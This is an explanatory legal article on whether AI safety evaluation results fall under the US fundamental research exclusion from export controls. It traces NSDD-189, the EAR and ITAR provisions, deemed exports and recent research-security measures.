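# The Fundamental Research Exclusion and AI Safety Evaluation Results

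## Export controls, secrecy rules and AI safety evaluation: the basics

The fundamental research exclusion keeps technical results outside United States export controls when they come from open research and the researchers intend to publish them. The idea goes back to NSDD-189, a 1985 directive that committed the Reagan administration to leaving such research unrestricted as far as possible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). Universities depend on the exclusion, which generally lets a laboratory share its findings with a visiting student from almost any country without first getting the government's permission.

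AI safety evaluations are structured tests of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, misbehaves or lends itself to misuse. They are a newer kind of research, and how the exclusion applies to them is less settled. The questions are whether their results can count as open research, which evaluators may publish and share with foreigners as they like, and what would end that status.

### What an export control is

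An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or information to certain foreign places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, which introduces one of the two main sets of regulations, lists national security, foreign policy and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the purposes of these controls.

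The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover items with both civil and military uses, purely civilian items, and some military items that do not warrant stricter treatment. People usually describe them as rules for "dual-use" items, meaning the first group. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives advanced AI chips, specialized radios and fracking equipment as examples of dual-use items.

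The stricter rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The ITAR cover defense articles such as fighter jets, missile systems, and biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Other agencies have narrower roles. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control some nuclear exports, and the Treasury runs sanctions.

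A license is the government's permission for an export that would otherwise be unlawful. An exporter applies to the agency, which either refuses or grants the license, usually with conditions. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying if the export meets stated conditions. The ITAR have a shorter list of exemptions that serve a similar purpose.

Export controls restrict only what reaches foreigners, whereas classification keeps a document from most Americans as well. Under the EAR, one American in the United States can give controlled technology to another without exporting it. Confidentiality alone does not make information export-controlled. *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, Florida International University's guide for its researchers, gives marketing material and financial statements as examples of information that export rules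 do not cover, even when it is highly confidential, because it is not technical. Classification and the separate rules for sensitive but unclassified government information can also restrict research results, but they work differently from export controls.

### How information is exported

The EAR control information under the name "technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of definitions describes as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. It can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a manual, a spoken remark, or something a visitor learns by looking. The ITAR equivalent is "technical data", which *§ 120.33 Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines as information required for activities such as the design, development, production or manufacture of defense articles. Both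 definitions cover only information that bears on making or using an item, which excludes much of what scientists write down.

An export can occur without anything being shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, counts technology as released when a foreign person inspects an item that reveals it, or when someone shares it orally or in writing. The ITAR rule is just as broad. Under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, an American needs a license to disclose technical data to a foreign person by speech, by sight or in a document, whether in person, by telephone or electronically, unless an exemption applies. An export can therefore be an email, a conversation over lunch or a screen visible to a colleague in London during a video call.

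Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and nobody deliberately stores it in certain listed countries. The route a file takes between servers therefore matters much less than who can read it at the other end.

When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person who is also in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies not organized to do business in the United States.

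Bloomfield and colleagues give an example from AI testing. An American tester in Washington sends evaluation results to a colleague in Palo Alto who happens to be a British citizen. The message never leaves the United States, and yet it is an export to the United Kingdom. (This assumes that the results contain controlled information. If they do not, the colleague's passport is irrelevant.)

The rules differ on which country counts as a person's own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a guidance document from before 2013, uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A release to an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom is therefore a release to the United Kingdom alone. Under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions* for its staff, a release is an export to every country where the person has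 ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, so a release to the same person would be an export to both India and the United Kingdom.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), an employer needs a license for a deemed export under the EAR only if it would need one to send the same technology to the foreign person's country, and even then an exception may apply. The bureau's stated policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorized uses or users and the applicant accepts the conditions. Each application can name only one foreign person and must include that person's résumé and a plan for keeping the technology from anyone who lacks permission.

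### Two steps: scope, then license

Most confusion about export controls comes from mixing up two questions: whether the regulations apply to the information at all and, if they do, whether a particular export needs a license. *Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's official guide to using the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), addresses them in that order.

The first step is to determine whether the information is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Every item in the United States, including technology, is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. Items controlled exclusively by another agency are excluded, so an exporter first checks whether the State Department's rules govern instead. Publication also removes information from the EAR, as do the fundamental research exclusion and a few smaller exclusions for things like university course teaching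 and published patents. Information outside the scope of the EAR needs no EAR license for any destination. However, Americans still may not support the spread of weapons of mass destruction, even if they use only public information.

The second step is to determine whether the export needs a license. The exporter must classify the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks those reasons against a chart of countries. An "X" where a reason meets the destination means that the export needs a license, unless an exception is available. The exporter must also consider who will receive the item and what they will do with it, because either can trigger a license requirement that the chart does not show.

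Suppose an American company holds unpublished, proprietary instructions for producing Nipah virus, a dangerous pathogen. At step one, the instructions are subject to the EAR because no exclusion applies. At step two, they are on the list, as Bloomfield and colleagues note of this kind of information. The company may well not need a license to show them to a Canadian employee, though, because the EAR allow certain biological technologies to be shared freely with the 43 members of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. It would probably have to apply for a license to show them to an employee from a country outside the group.

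Anything that is subject to the EAR but does not appear on the Commerce Control List falls into a residual class called EAR99. According to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*, most products, services and technologies within the scope of the EAR are in this class, and they need no license in most situations. Even sophisticated technical knowledge is EAR99 if no entry on the list describes it. The same Commerce Department page could mislead a researcher on this point because it describes EAR99 items as generally low-technology consumer goods.

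EAR99 items rarely need a license, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item* warns that they may require one when they are bound for a prohibited end user, a prohibited use or a destination of concern. In an example from the older FAQs, an Indian researcher on sabbatical joins an American firm's training program, where the staff will discuss proprietary technology that ordinarily needs no license for India. The researcher's home institution is on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. The firm has to apply for a license because the researcher still works for the listed institution, so sharing the technology with the researcher amounts to sharing it with the institution. The listing would not have mattered if the discussion had covered only information outside the EAR.

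The exclusion is therefore worth having even for researchers whose work looks harmless. Losing it changes only the outcome of step one, making the results subject to the EAR. Whether anyone then needs a license depends on step two, and EAR99 results usually don't require one.

The ITAR are much more restrictive than the EAR and have no counterpart to EAR99. Once information counts as technical data, nearly every export of it to a foreign person needs the State Department's approval, and the exemptions for close allies (Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia) don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The outcome under the ITAR therefore depends almost entirely on step one.

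### What an AI safety evaluation is

Some AI safety evaluations measure whether a model can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems or making a weapon. Others look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving users, or for ways a user could prompt it to bypass its safeguards.

The overlap with export law is easiest to see in biology, where Bloomfield and colleagues describe how models are tested. Testers write short-answer questions to find out what a model knows about biological weapons. They give it longer, multi-step tasks, in which it has to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols. They ask it to engineer harmless organisms, as a proxy for how creatively it could engineer harmful ones. They hold extended conversations with it to judge whether it would make an attacker more skillful. They also record how easily its safeguards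 can be bypassed with cleverly worded requests, a technique known as jailbreaking.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do much of this testing on their own models. They also bring in third-party evaluators (outside people or organizations); Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights. Governments test models too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Like BIS, it is part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. An employee of an AI company, an outside contractor, a university professor and a civil servant might all run much the same test on the same model, but under different contracts and publication rules, and whether the exclusion applies depends heavily on those terms.

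An evaluation produces several kinds of results. These include scores, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly, and the method, including how the testers chose the tasks and graded the answers. They also include the prompts and full transcripts of the model's responses. Usually a report draws on all of these and gives the testers' judgment of the risk. A score may be a single number, while a transcript from the same test may contain many pages of laboratory instructions. The two-step test applies to each piece of information separately, so some results of an evaluation may be freely shared across borders while others may not.

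The deemed-export rule is a practical problem because foreign experts are common in this work. Many leading biosecurity specialists are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or European Union countries. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate the wait for a first export authorization at a month or more, but competition pushes AI companies to finish an evaluation within weeks. Either agency can issue an authorization that lasts several years and covers repeated disclosures to named people, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay. It still has to know in advance who will be on the team and what information they are likely to get from the model.

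## NSDD-189: research is either classified or open

A research team whose results qualify for the fundamental research exclusion can share them without such authorization. The policy behind the exclusion, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), followed a long dispute over whether open American science was helping the Soviet Union arm itself. Under the directive, government agencies must either classify the fundamental research they fund or leave it open.

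### The dispute over Soviet access, 1976 to 1985

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on export controls. The task force, chaired by Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy, wanted the government to focus less on finished products and more on design and manufacturing know-how, because a country gains more from learning to make something than from buying it. People pass on know-how through training, visits and conversation, so the advice drew attention to what American scientists and engineers were telling foreigners. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a guest column in the November 1985 Physics Today, Lewis Branscomb, then IBM's chief scientist, traced the debate over restraints on scientific communication to the Bucy report.

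By 1982 senior officials were calling for tighter controls on scientific papers and face-to-face meetings, according to a National Academy of Sciences report from that year quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). Agencies had already begun to act. In August 1982, authors withdrew more than a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department warned that presenting them to an international audience might break export law.

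The Academy's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, was the work of a panel under Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were among its sponsors. Corson's panel accepted that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. It recommended leaving most university research open and classifying the rest where secrecy was necessary. Between the two it saw a narrow gray area, where limits short of classification might make sense. A technology had to meet all four of these criteria to fall into it:

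- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

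For government-funded work in the gray area, the panel suggested mild contract terms. The sponsor could keep citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project, and the authors would send their manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

In February 1983 Reagan ordered officials to study technology transfer and draft a directive, as the White House's *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983) records. The government did not settle its policy on research until September 1985. Branscomb gave some of the credit to Richard Perle and his colleagues at the Defense Department for coming to understand the scientists' difficulties. The resulting directive treats research as either classified or open, with no category in between.

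### The directive, clause by clause

The White House's one-page *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the scientific community. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product utilization, because companies or governments ordinarily restrict those results.

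This definition depends on whether the results are normally published, not on how sensitive the subject is. A university chemist who studies explosives and publishes can be doing fundamental research, while a chemist who improves a shampoo formula for a manufacturer probably isn't. The definition covers both basic and applied research. Branscomb pointed out in Physics Today that it is not tied to universities, so in principle it includes open, nonproprietary work at corporate and national laboratories.

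The next clause sets the general policy that the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." The White House gave no test of what is possible, so the clause on its own would give researchers little to rely on. Most of the policy's practical effect comes from the clauses that follow.

One of them makes classification the mechanism for controlling information from federally funded fundamental research wherever national security requires it. This clause eliminated Corson's gray area. An agency that is uneasy about an unclassified project must either classify the work, with all the formality that involves, or let the results out. It may not settle for a private understanding with the professor or a right to edit the paper. Branscomb observed that many campuses would turn down a classified project, so classifying also has a drawback for the agency.

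The directive also requires each agency to determine whether classification is appropriate before awarding a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. A research group should therefore know at the start whether its work will be classified. But agencies must also review all their awards periodically for potential classification, so they can still classify a project that began in the open.

The last sentence prohibits agencies from restricting "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." "Reporting" covers papers and talks. "Conduct" is broader and presumably includes who may work on the project, which matters to any laboratory with foreign students.

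### Whether the exception is a loophole

Export control laws are statutes, and scientists quickly noticed the problem. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the closing phrase as a loophole through which the administration was taking back control. The article drew on a cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum's drafters emphasized that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws passed for that purpose, but did not remind them to preserve openness or use those laws cautiously.

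Branscomb had noticed this too. He called it a second, "more subtle" way for agencies to restrict research, after classification. He cited the Export Administration Act, which then governed dual-use exports, and the law behind the ITAR. If those laws cover a conversation between a professor and a foreign graduate student, the directive's ban on restrictions does not protect it. On this reading, the exception leaves in place the controls that scientists had been complaining about.

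The export regulations themselves, however, exclude fundamental research. Branscomb reported in 1985 that the Commerce Department was redrafting the relevant part of its rules, using language from an interagency task force that tried to follow the spirit of the directive. The exclusion is now in the EAR at 15 CFR 734.8, which Mayer Brown treats as consistent with NSDD-189.

That is a good answer to the critics of the 1980s, but the protection it describes comes from the regulations. The agencies that wrote the exclusion could rewrite it, and Congress could override it. For example, according to a 2001 handout from COGR, an association of research universities, Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites and their related data, out of the Commerce Department's jurisdiction and placed them under the ITAR. University space scientists had to deal with the new controls even though,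 as the handout noted, nobody had revoked NSDD-189.

### Legal force and reaffirmations

NSDD-189 is a presidential directive to the heads of executive branch departments and agencies (White House, 1985). It does not bind Congress, and a researcher probably could not sue to enforce it. A president can revoke or replace it at any time without asking Congress.

NSDD-189's prohibition also covers only federally funded research, so it does not guarantee that the results will stay unrestricted when a company pays for its own AI safety evaluation. The exclusion in the export regulations is more useful to such a company because it does not depend on who funds the research.

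Any president could drop the policy, but later officials have reaffirmed it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, did so in November 2001, less than two months after the September 11 attacks, in a letter on export controls and fundamental research that COGR has republished. Rice committed only to keeping NSDD-189 in effect pending the administration's review of export policies that affect basic research. No replacement followed, and the National Academies count the letter among several explicit reaffirmations of the directive, which is still in force.

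The Defense Department followed with two memoranda. In 2008 John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, wrote to the military departments about "Contracted Fundamental Research" and attached a copy of the directive. The Association of American Universities published his memorandum under the heading *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued further guidance in 2010, repeating that the department would not restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research except as required by statutes, regulations or executive orders. Reagan's exception had mentioned only statutes. A regulation or executive order is much easier to produce than an act of Congress, so Carter's wording leaves more room for future limits.

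Outside advisers have also backed the policy. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed it in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) and again in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024). The second review concluded that the directive's principles remain valid, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it also listed several changes since 1985: civilian innovation now matters more to military strength, academic research has moved closer to commercial use, the internet has made research global, and China has replaced the Soviet Union as the main worry.

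### Pressure on the policy since 2021

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on January 14, 2021, to protect government-supported research from foreign interference. It requires people with significant influence over that research to disclose foreign ties that could create conflicts of interest or commitment. The Biden administration kept the policy and wrote guidance for carrying it out. NSPM-33 leaves NSDD-189 in place. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting rules as managing the risks of certain relationships and behavior, whereas classification and export controls restrict information.

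Many members of Congress thought this too weak. In December 2023 the House select committee on China adopted a bipartisan report whose proposals included a ban on research with Chinese bodies involved in military work and export licenses for some university research, according to Taylor's *CCP Committee Proposes Research Security and Tech Development Initiatives* (2023), written for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The House Select Committee on China's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a majority staff report written with the House education committee, challenged NSDD-189 by name. The staff found 8,829 papers from the previous decade that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had coauthors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of these had coauthors directly affiliated with China's defense research and industrial base. The two committees wanted to prohibit all research collaboration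 with the "highest risk entities", according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024). Three more House reports on similar themes followed in 2025.

Some of this has become law, all of it through the annual defense acts. The act for fiscal year 2025 barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research done with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and the act for 2026 extended the limit, according to summaries by the AAU. The list names 130 organizations in China, Russia and Iran, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The ban took effect in fiscal year 2026 and covers formal partnerships with a listed organization, work with its employees and use of its equipment.

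The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has gone further on its own authority. In January 2026 it stopped giving fundamental research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies and began planning automated vetting of applicants, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) adds that each year the department will spot-check at least a quarter of its ordinary fundamental research awards and every award that already has security conditions. That August the department gave 30 universities two weeks to review their ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list. By October some had cut foreign ties to comply, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

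The NSF, a civilian agency that funds a lot of university science, announced a similar step in July 2026. According to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, the planned policy would prohibit using NSF money for research with organizations on government restricted-party lists. It would also bar the senior people on an NSF award from holding positions at those organizations or taking research support from them.

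Other proposals have stalled or are still pending. H.R. 5253 and S. 2755, the House and Senate versions of the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, date from September 2025. They would bar every federal agency from funding universities for fundamental research with a broad class of foreign bodies, including any Chinese university that does research in support of national defense. Mayer Brown still described them as draft legislation in March 2026. Congress left another bill with similar origins, the SAFE Research Act, out of the 2026 defense act after higher education associations opposed it. It also dropped an amendment that would have required universities to track certain former researchers from Pentagon-funded work on items subject to dual-use export controls, and to tell the Commerce Department if any went to work with a designated foreign body.

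The White House has so far shown more interest in vetting researchers and their partners than in restricting what they publish. Its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, credits NSPM-33 with keeping American research open while making it more secure. The strategy proposes automated vetting of grant applications, continuous monitoring of some funded projects and a ban on funding for high-risk entities. Its chapter on research security does not propose restricting publication of unclassified results. Elsewhere, the strategy promises to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing to national security work.

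No president appears to have revoked or amended NSDD-189, which Mayer Brown called "still-current" in March 2026. The fundamental research exclusion in 15 CFR 734.8 also appears to be intact. In November 2026 the Commerce Department amended the part of the EAR that contains the exclusion, but the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is about advanced chips and data centers and does not mention fundamental research.

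The new funding bans are still hard to reconcile with the directive, because NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on the conduct of unclassified research, and choosing collaborators is part of conducting it. The ban on working with Section 1286 institutions fits within the exception because Congress enacted it. The NSF's planned policy fits less clearly. The agency might cite one of the research security laws that Congress has passed, or argue that a condition on who may share its money is not a restriction on research.

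### The case for narrowing and the case for openness

The House staff who wrote *CCP on the Quad* accept that NSDD-189 is appropriate for most fields. Their objection concerns technologies with both civil and military uses, and other critical or emerging ones, among which they count AI. Researchers in these fields learn a great deal that never appears in the published paper, and this practical know-how is often what turns a finding into a working device. Publishing the results therefore does not make the collaboration harmless. (Bucy's task force had valued know-how for much the same reason.)

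The staff also point to an inconsistency in the export rules. Tianjin University is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so an American company needs a license to send it certain technologies. But an American professor can use public money to develop something more advanced with the same university, if the work is fundamental research. The staff add that the exchange is lopsided, because China uses American openness while tightly controlling its own information.

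Defenders of openness answer that restrictions would hurt American security too. The National Academies argue that export controls on research would do security net harm by impeding the flow of ideas on which progress depends. The United States also relies on foreign talent. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that more than 20 percent of the country's science and engineering workforce was born abroad. Some of those people might go elsewhere if laboratories had to screen them by nationality. In Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026), experts said that the erosion of research ties was hurting both the United States and China.

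Universities also dispute the evidence. COGR has relayed concerns about later House reports that, like *CCP on the Quad*, rely heavily on counts of coauthored papers. A shared byline does not show how closely two people worked together, and the institution listed for an author may not be where that author worked during the research. The counts are especially weak support for the argument about know-how, since a published paper cannot show what its authors taught each other outside it. The six case studies in *CCP on the Quad* are better evidence because they describe individual researchers who took senior posts at Chinese institutions while receiving federal money. They suggest that the problem is real but do not show how common it is.

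Even if the House staff are right about know-how, their argument supports limits on who works in the laboratory and gives little reason to withhold a paper that contains none of that know-how. Congress and the agencies have mostly followed this distinction so far, restricting partners but not publication. The argument would be different for a paper that was dangerous no matter who wrote it, and under NSDD-189, agencies are already supposed to classify federally funded work of that kind.

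## What the export regulations exclude

An unclassified paper can still fall under export controls. When the Commerce Department revised its definitions, one commenter argued that the government may restrict research it has funded only by classifying it, as NSDD-189 appears to promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) rejected the comment as "incorrect" because the EAR also cover unclassified technology, including the results of government-funded research that do not meet the exclusion's conditions. A researcher who wants to show unclassified results to foreigners therefore has to satisfy the regulation and cannot simply cite the directive.

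The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (15 CFR 734.8) excludes technology or software from the EAR if it arises during or results from fundamental research and "is intended to be published". The words "arises during" extend the exclusion to a laboratory's drafts, unfinished code and whiteboard conversations.

### Technology and software, but not objects

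The bureau's 2015 draft of the rule covered only "technology". Thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that scientists may write up a finding in a computer language as well as in English, and the bureau added software. Two others asked it to add commodities, meaning physical goods. The bureau refused because it believed the policy reasons for excluding fundamental research apply only to technology and software.

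A laboratory that invents a new sensor can send the paper, design files and control code to a colleague in Seoul without a license if it intends to publish them all. It must still check the Commerce Control List before shipping the sensor itself.

Some findings need no exclusion because they are not technology. For example, a report that an engine failed in 12 of 40 trials may not help a reader build or run the engine. If it does not, the researchers' plans to publish it do not matter.

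### Research that people ordinarily publish

Under the EAR, fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security ..." The last condition has its own rules on sponsors' and agencies' rights of review.

This definition is shorter than the one in NSDD-189 because the bureau dropped "basic" and "applied" in 2016. It reasoned that the core idea is research that people will publish and share without restriction, and that separating basic from applied research would not change the outcome of any case. It added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its technical advisory committees. It had also considered the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected, mostly because they found it vague. They proposed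 the present wording about accepted restrictions instead.

The bureau maintains that the short definition has the same scope as the long one, which leaves some doubt about a company that develops a product and openly publishes everything it learns. NSDD-189 seems to treat this work as industrial development, which it does not protect. But the EAR definition no longer mentions industrial development, and the bureau's account of the core idea supports excluding the company's work. The exclusion probably applies, though a cautious lawyer might want the bureau's opinion first.

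Section 734.8 treats results as "intended to be published" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. In practice, the test is therefore mostly about what the researchers are allowed to do, rather than what they have in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication counts whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

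The words "to the extent" also mean that one project can produce both kinds of result. If a team is free to publish nine findings and has agreed to keep a tenth secret, the tenth gets no protection from its neighbors. (The agreement may also put the status of the whole project in doubt.)

Under a note to 734.8, excluded results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The note does not cover data that nobody has written up yet. These are probably still excluded, since the team remains free to publish them.

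### The day before and the day after publication

A separate rule, 15 CFR 734.7 (*Published*), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and ordinary websites all count. The rule applies whether the information came from a university, a hobbyist or a weapons manufacturer.

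Suppose a nonprofit in California has written software that searches other programs for security flaws, and an entry on the Commerce Control List describes the software. The team will post the code and a paper on Tuesday, and nobody has the right to stop them.

On Monday the code is not public, so the team relies on section 734.8. A Chinese colleague in the office can read the code, and the team can email it to a collaborator in Paris, because it came out of fundamental research and the team is about to publish it. A company that had obtained the same code under a confidentiality agreement could not use the exclusion to pass it on.

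Section 734.7 applies on Tuesday, once the code is online. From then on, the EAR do not restrict anyone from sending the posted version to anyone else, and nobody has to show that it began as fundamental research. Section 734.7 does not cover material that the team left off the website, which still depends on 734.8 for its exclusion.

If the team had decided on Monday night, before posting the code, to sell it to a firm that wanted it secret, the exclusion would have ended with that decision. If the team had waited until Wednesday to decide this, the version already posted would probably have remained free of export controls.

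The two rules overlap in one place. Under 734.7, a manuscript, dataset or algorithm counts as published once its author submits it to coauthors, journal editors and reviewers, the organizers of open conferences, or other researchers doing fundamental research, intending that it will become public if accepted. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already stated, in a set of worked questions that the government used to print with the regulations, that scientists needed no license to send a paper to a foreign journal for review.

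One commenter in 2016 called internet posting a "loophole" in the publication rule, since the website might be obscure and the information might stay up only briefly. Another said the draft wording seemed to free controlled technology from control once it was released. The bureau confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. It acknowledged that the definition does not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.

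Two kinds of published material remain subject to the EAR: some encryption software, and computer files posted online that are ready to run on a 3D printer or machine tool to produce certain firearms or their frames or receivers. The government kept control of both by naming them in the regulation, and it could in principle do the same for another class of public information.

### Inputs and results

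Research usually starts with existing inputs, such as a sponsor's data, a purchased instrument or licensed software. Inputs that were controlled before the project stay controlled during it. Under a note to 734.8, the exclusion does not cover technology or software subject to the EAR that is released to researchers for use in fundamental research. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, extends the warning to inputs covered by the ITAR.

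The University of Hawaii explains this to its staff as a difference between "input data" and "output data". Foreign nationals may be able to see everything a project produces but not the information its sponsor supplied.

Suppose an aerospace company gives a university confidential design data for a heat shield. The university team uses the data to build a general model of how heat-shield materials crack, which the team is free to publish. A doctoral student from India can work on the model and take drafts home. Whether she can also see the company's design data depends on how the Commerce Control List classifies them and whether a license is needed for India. The university might have to keep the design data separate from the model files.

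AI evaluations can have the same structure. If a developer gives an outside tester confidential technical details of its model, those details keep their export status even if the tester later publishes all its findings.

Equipment is a little easier to handle, at least inside the United States. Sending a controlled microscope abroad may require a license, but letting a foreign student stand next to it may not. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that an inspection releases technology only if it actually reveals some, and that merely seeing equipment does not necessarily do so. But giving the student the manufacturer's confidential design documents could well be a deemed export.

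The bureau's first draft of the note on inputs would have denied the exclusion to information, equipment and software used in research unless they had come from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters complained that this arbitrarily narrowed NSDD-189, and the bureau replaced it with the present sentence. Section 734.7 keeps the point about earlier research by treating material as published when its authors give it to others doing fundamental research and intend it to become public. One open project can therefore build on a dataset that another has shared but not yet published.

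### Companies, nonprofits and work abroad

Research at any kind of institution can qualify for the EAR exclusion. The 2016 rule made this clearer by removing most references to where research takes place, but companies could already qualify. The earlier text (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) had separate paragraphs for universities, for federal agencies and their research centers, and for businesses. Research done anywhere else, which would have included independent nonprofits, followed the rules for businesses.

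Under those rules, corporate research became fundamental research when, and to the extent that, the researchers were free to make the results public. That test still makes sense for a company laboratory. Most employers can veto their staff's papers, so the researchers are probably not free to publish until the company agrees. A firm that commits at the start to releasing a project's results is in a much stronger position to claim the exclusion than one that decides after seeing them.

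The regulation used to give universities an explicit advantage by stating that their research was presumed to be fundamental. In 2016, eleven commenters asked the bureau to keep that sentence. It declined, saying that the presumption still existed but had no effect on the legal status of any technology. Whether results are excluded depends on whether they meet the conditions, not on who produced them. A nonprofit that publishes freely should therefore have as good a claim to the exclusion as a university, although it may have to explain more often why its results qualify.

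The present text of 734.8 has no geographical limit either. Some guidance still in circulation reflects the old wording, which defined a university as an American one. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, written for research administrators, for example, describes the EAR as covering university research only when it takes place in the United States. An American team can now do open research in Nairobi or Munich and keep the exclusion for its results. But taking controlled technology along is an export, and the host country's own law also applies.

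### The narrower ITAR rule

Most research doesn't involve the ITAR, but for research that does, the protection is much weaker. The ITAR have no separate section on fundamental research. The exclusion comes from reading two definitions together, as AUECO, an association of university export control officers, explained in a 2014 paper. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Technical data* excludes information in the public domain, and the definition of "public domain" lists fundamental research.

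That item, in *Public domain* (22 CFR 120.34), covers fundamental research "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." Companies, independent nonprofits and foreign universities cannot use it. An American professor who spends a year in a laboratory at Oxford has at best a doubtful claim, since the work is not obviously "at" the home institution. If two teams ran identical experiments and planned identical papers, only the one at an accredited American university could discuss its results with foreigners before publication.

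Read literally, the definition might not protect even the university team's results while they are still in draft. It first describes public-domain information as information "which is published", then lists fundamental research as one of the ways this happens. The University of South Florida takes roughly this view, advising that unpublished results may not be in the public domain unless the responsible agency has approved them for unlimited release.

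A good argument for the broader reading is that every other item on the list describes a way of making information public, so the one on fundamental research would add very little if it applied only after publication. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) also supports this reading. It proposed moving fundamental research into its own definition, covering technical data that "arises during, or results from" the research, and described the new text as consistent with the old except in its treatment of government-funded work. The department never adopted the change, and the ITAR keep the older wording. Universities that rely on the broader reading are probably right, but they have less support for it than under the EAR.

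For everyone else, the way to exclude information from the ITAR is to publish it, and the regulations differ on this too. The ITAR's list of publication routes is dated. It includes newsstands, bookstores and second-class mail, and it counts a talk at an open conference only if the conference is in the United States. The only item broad enough to include a website covers unlimited distribution in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency".

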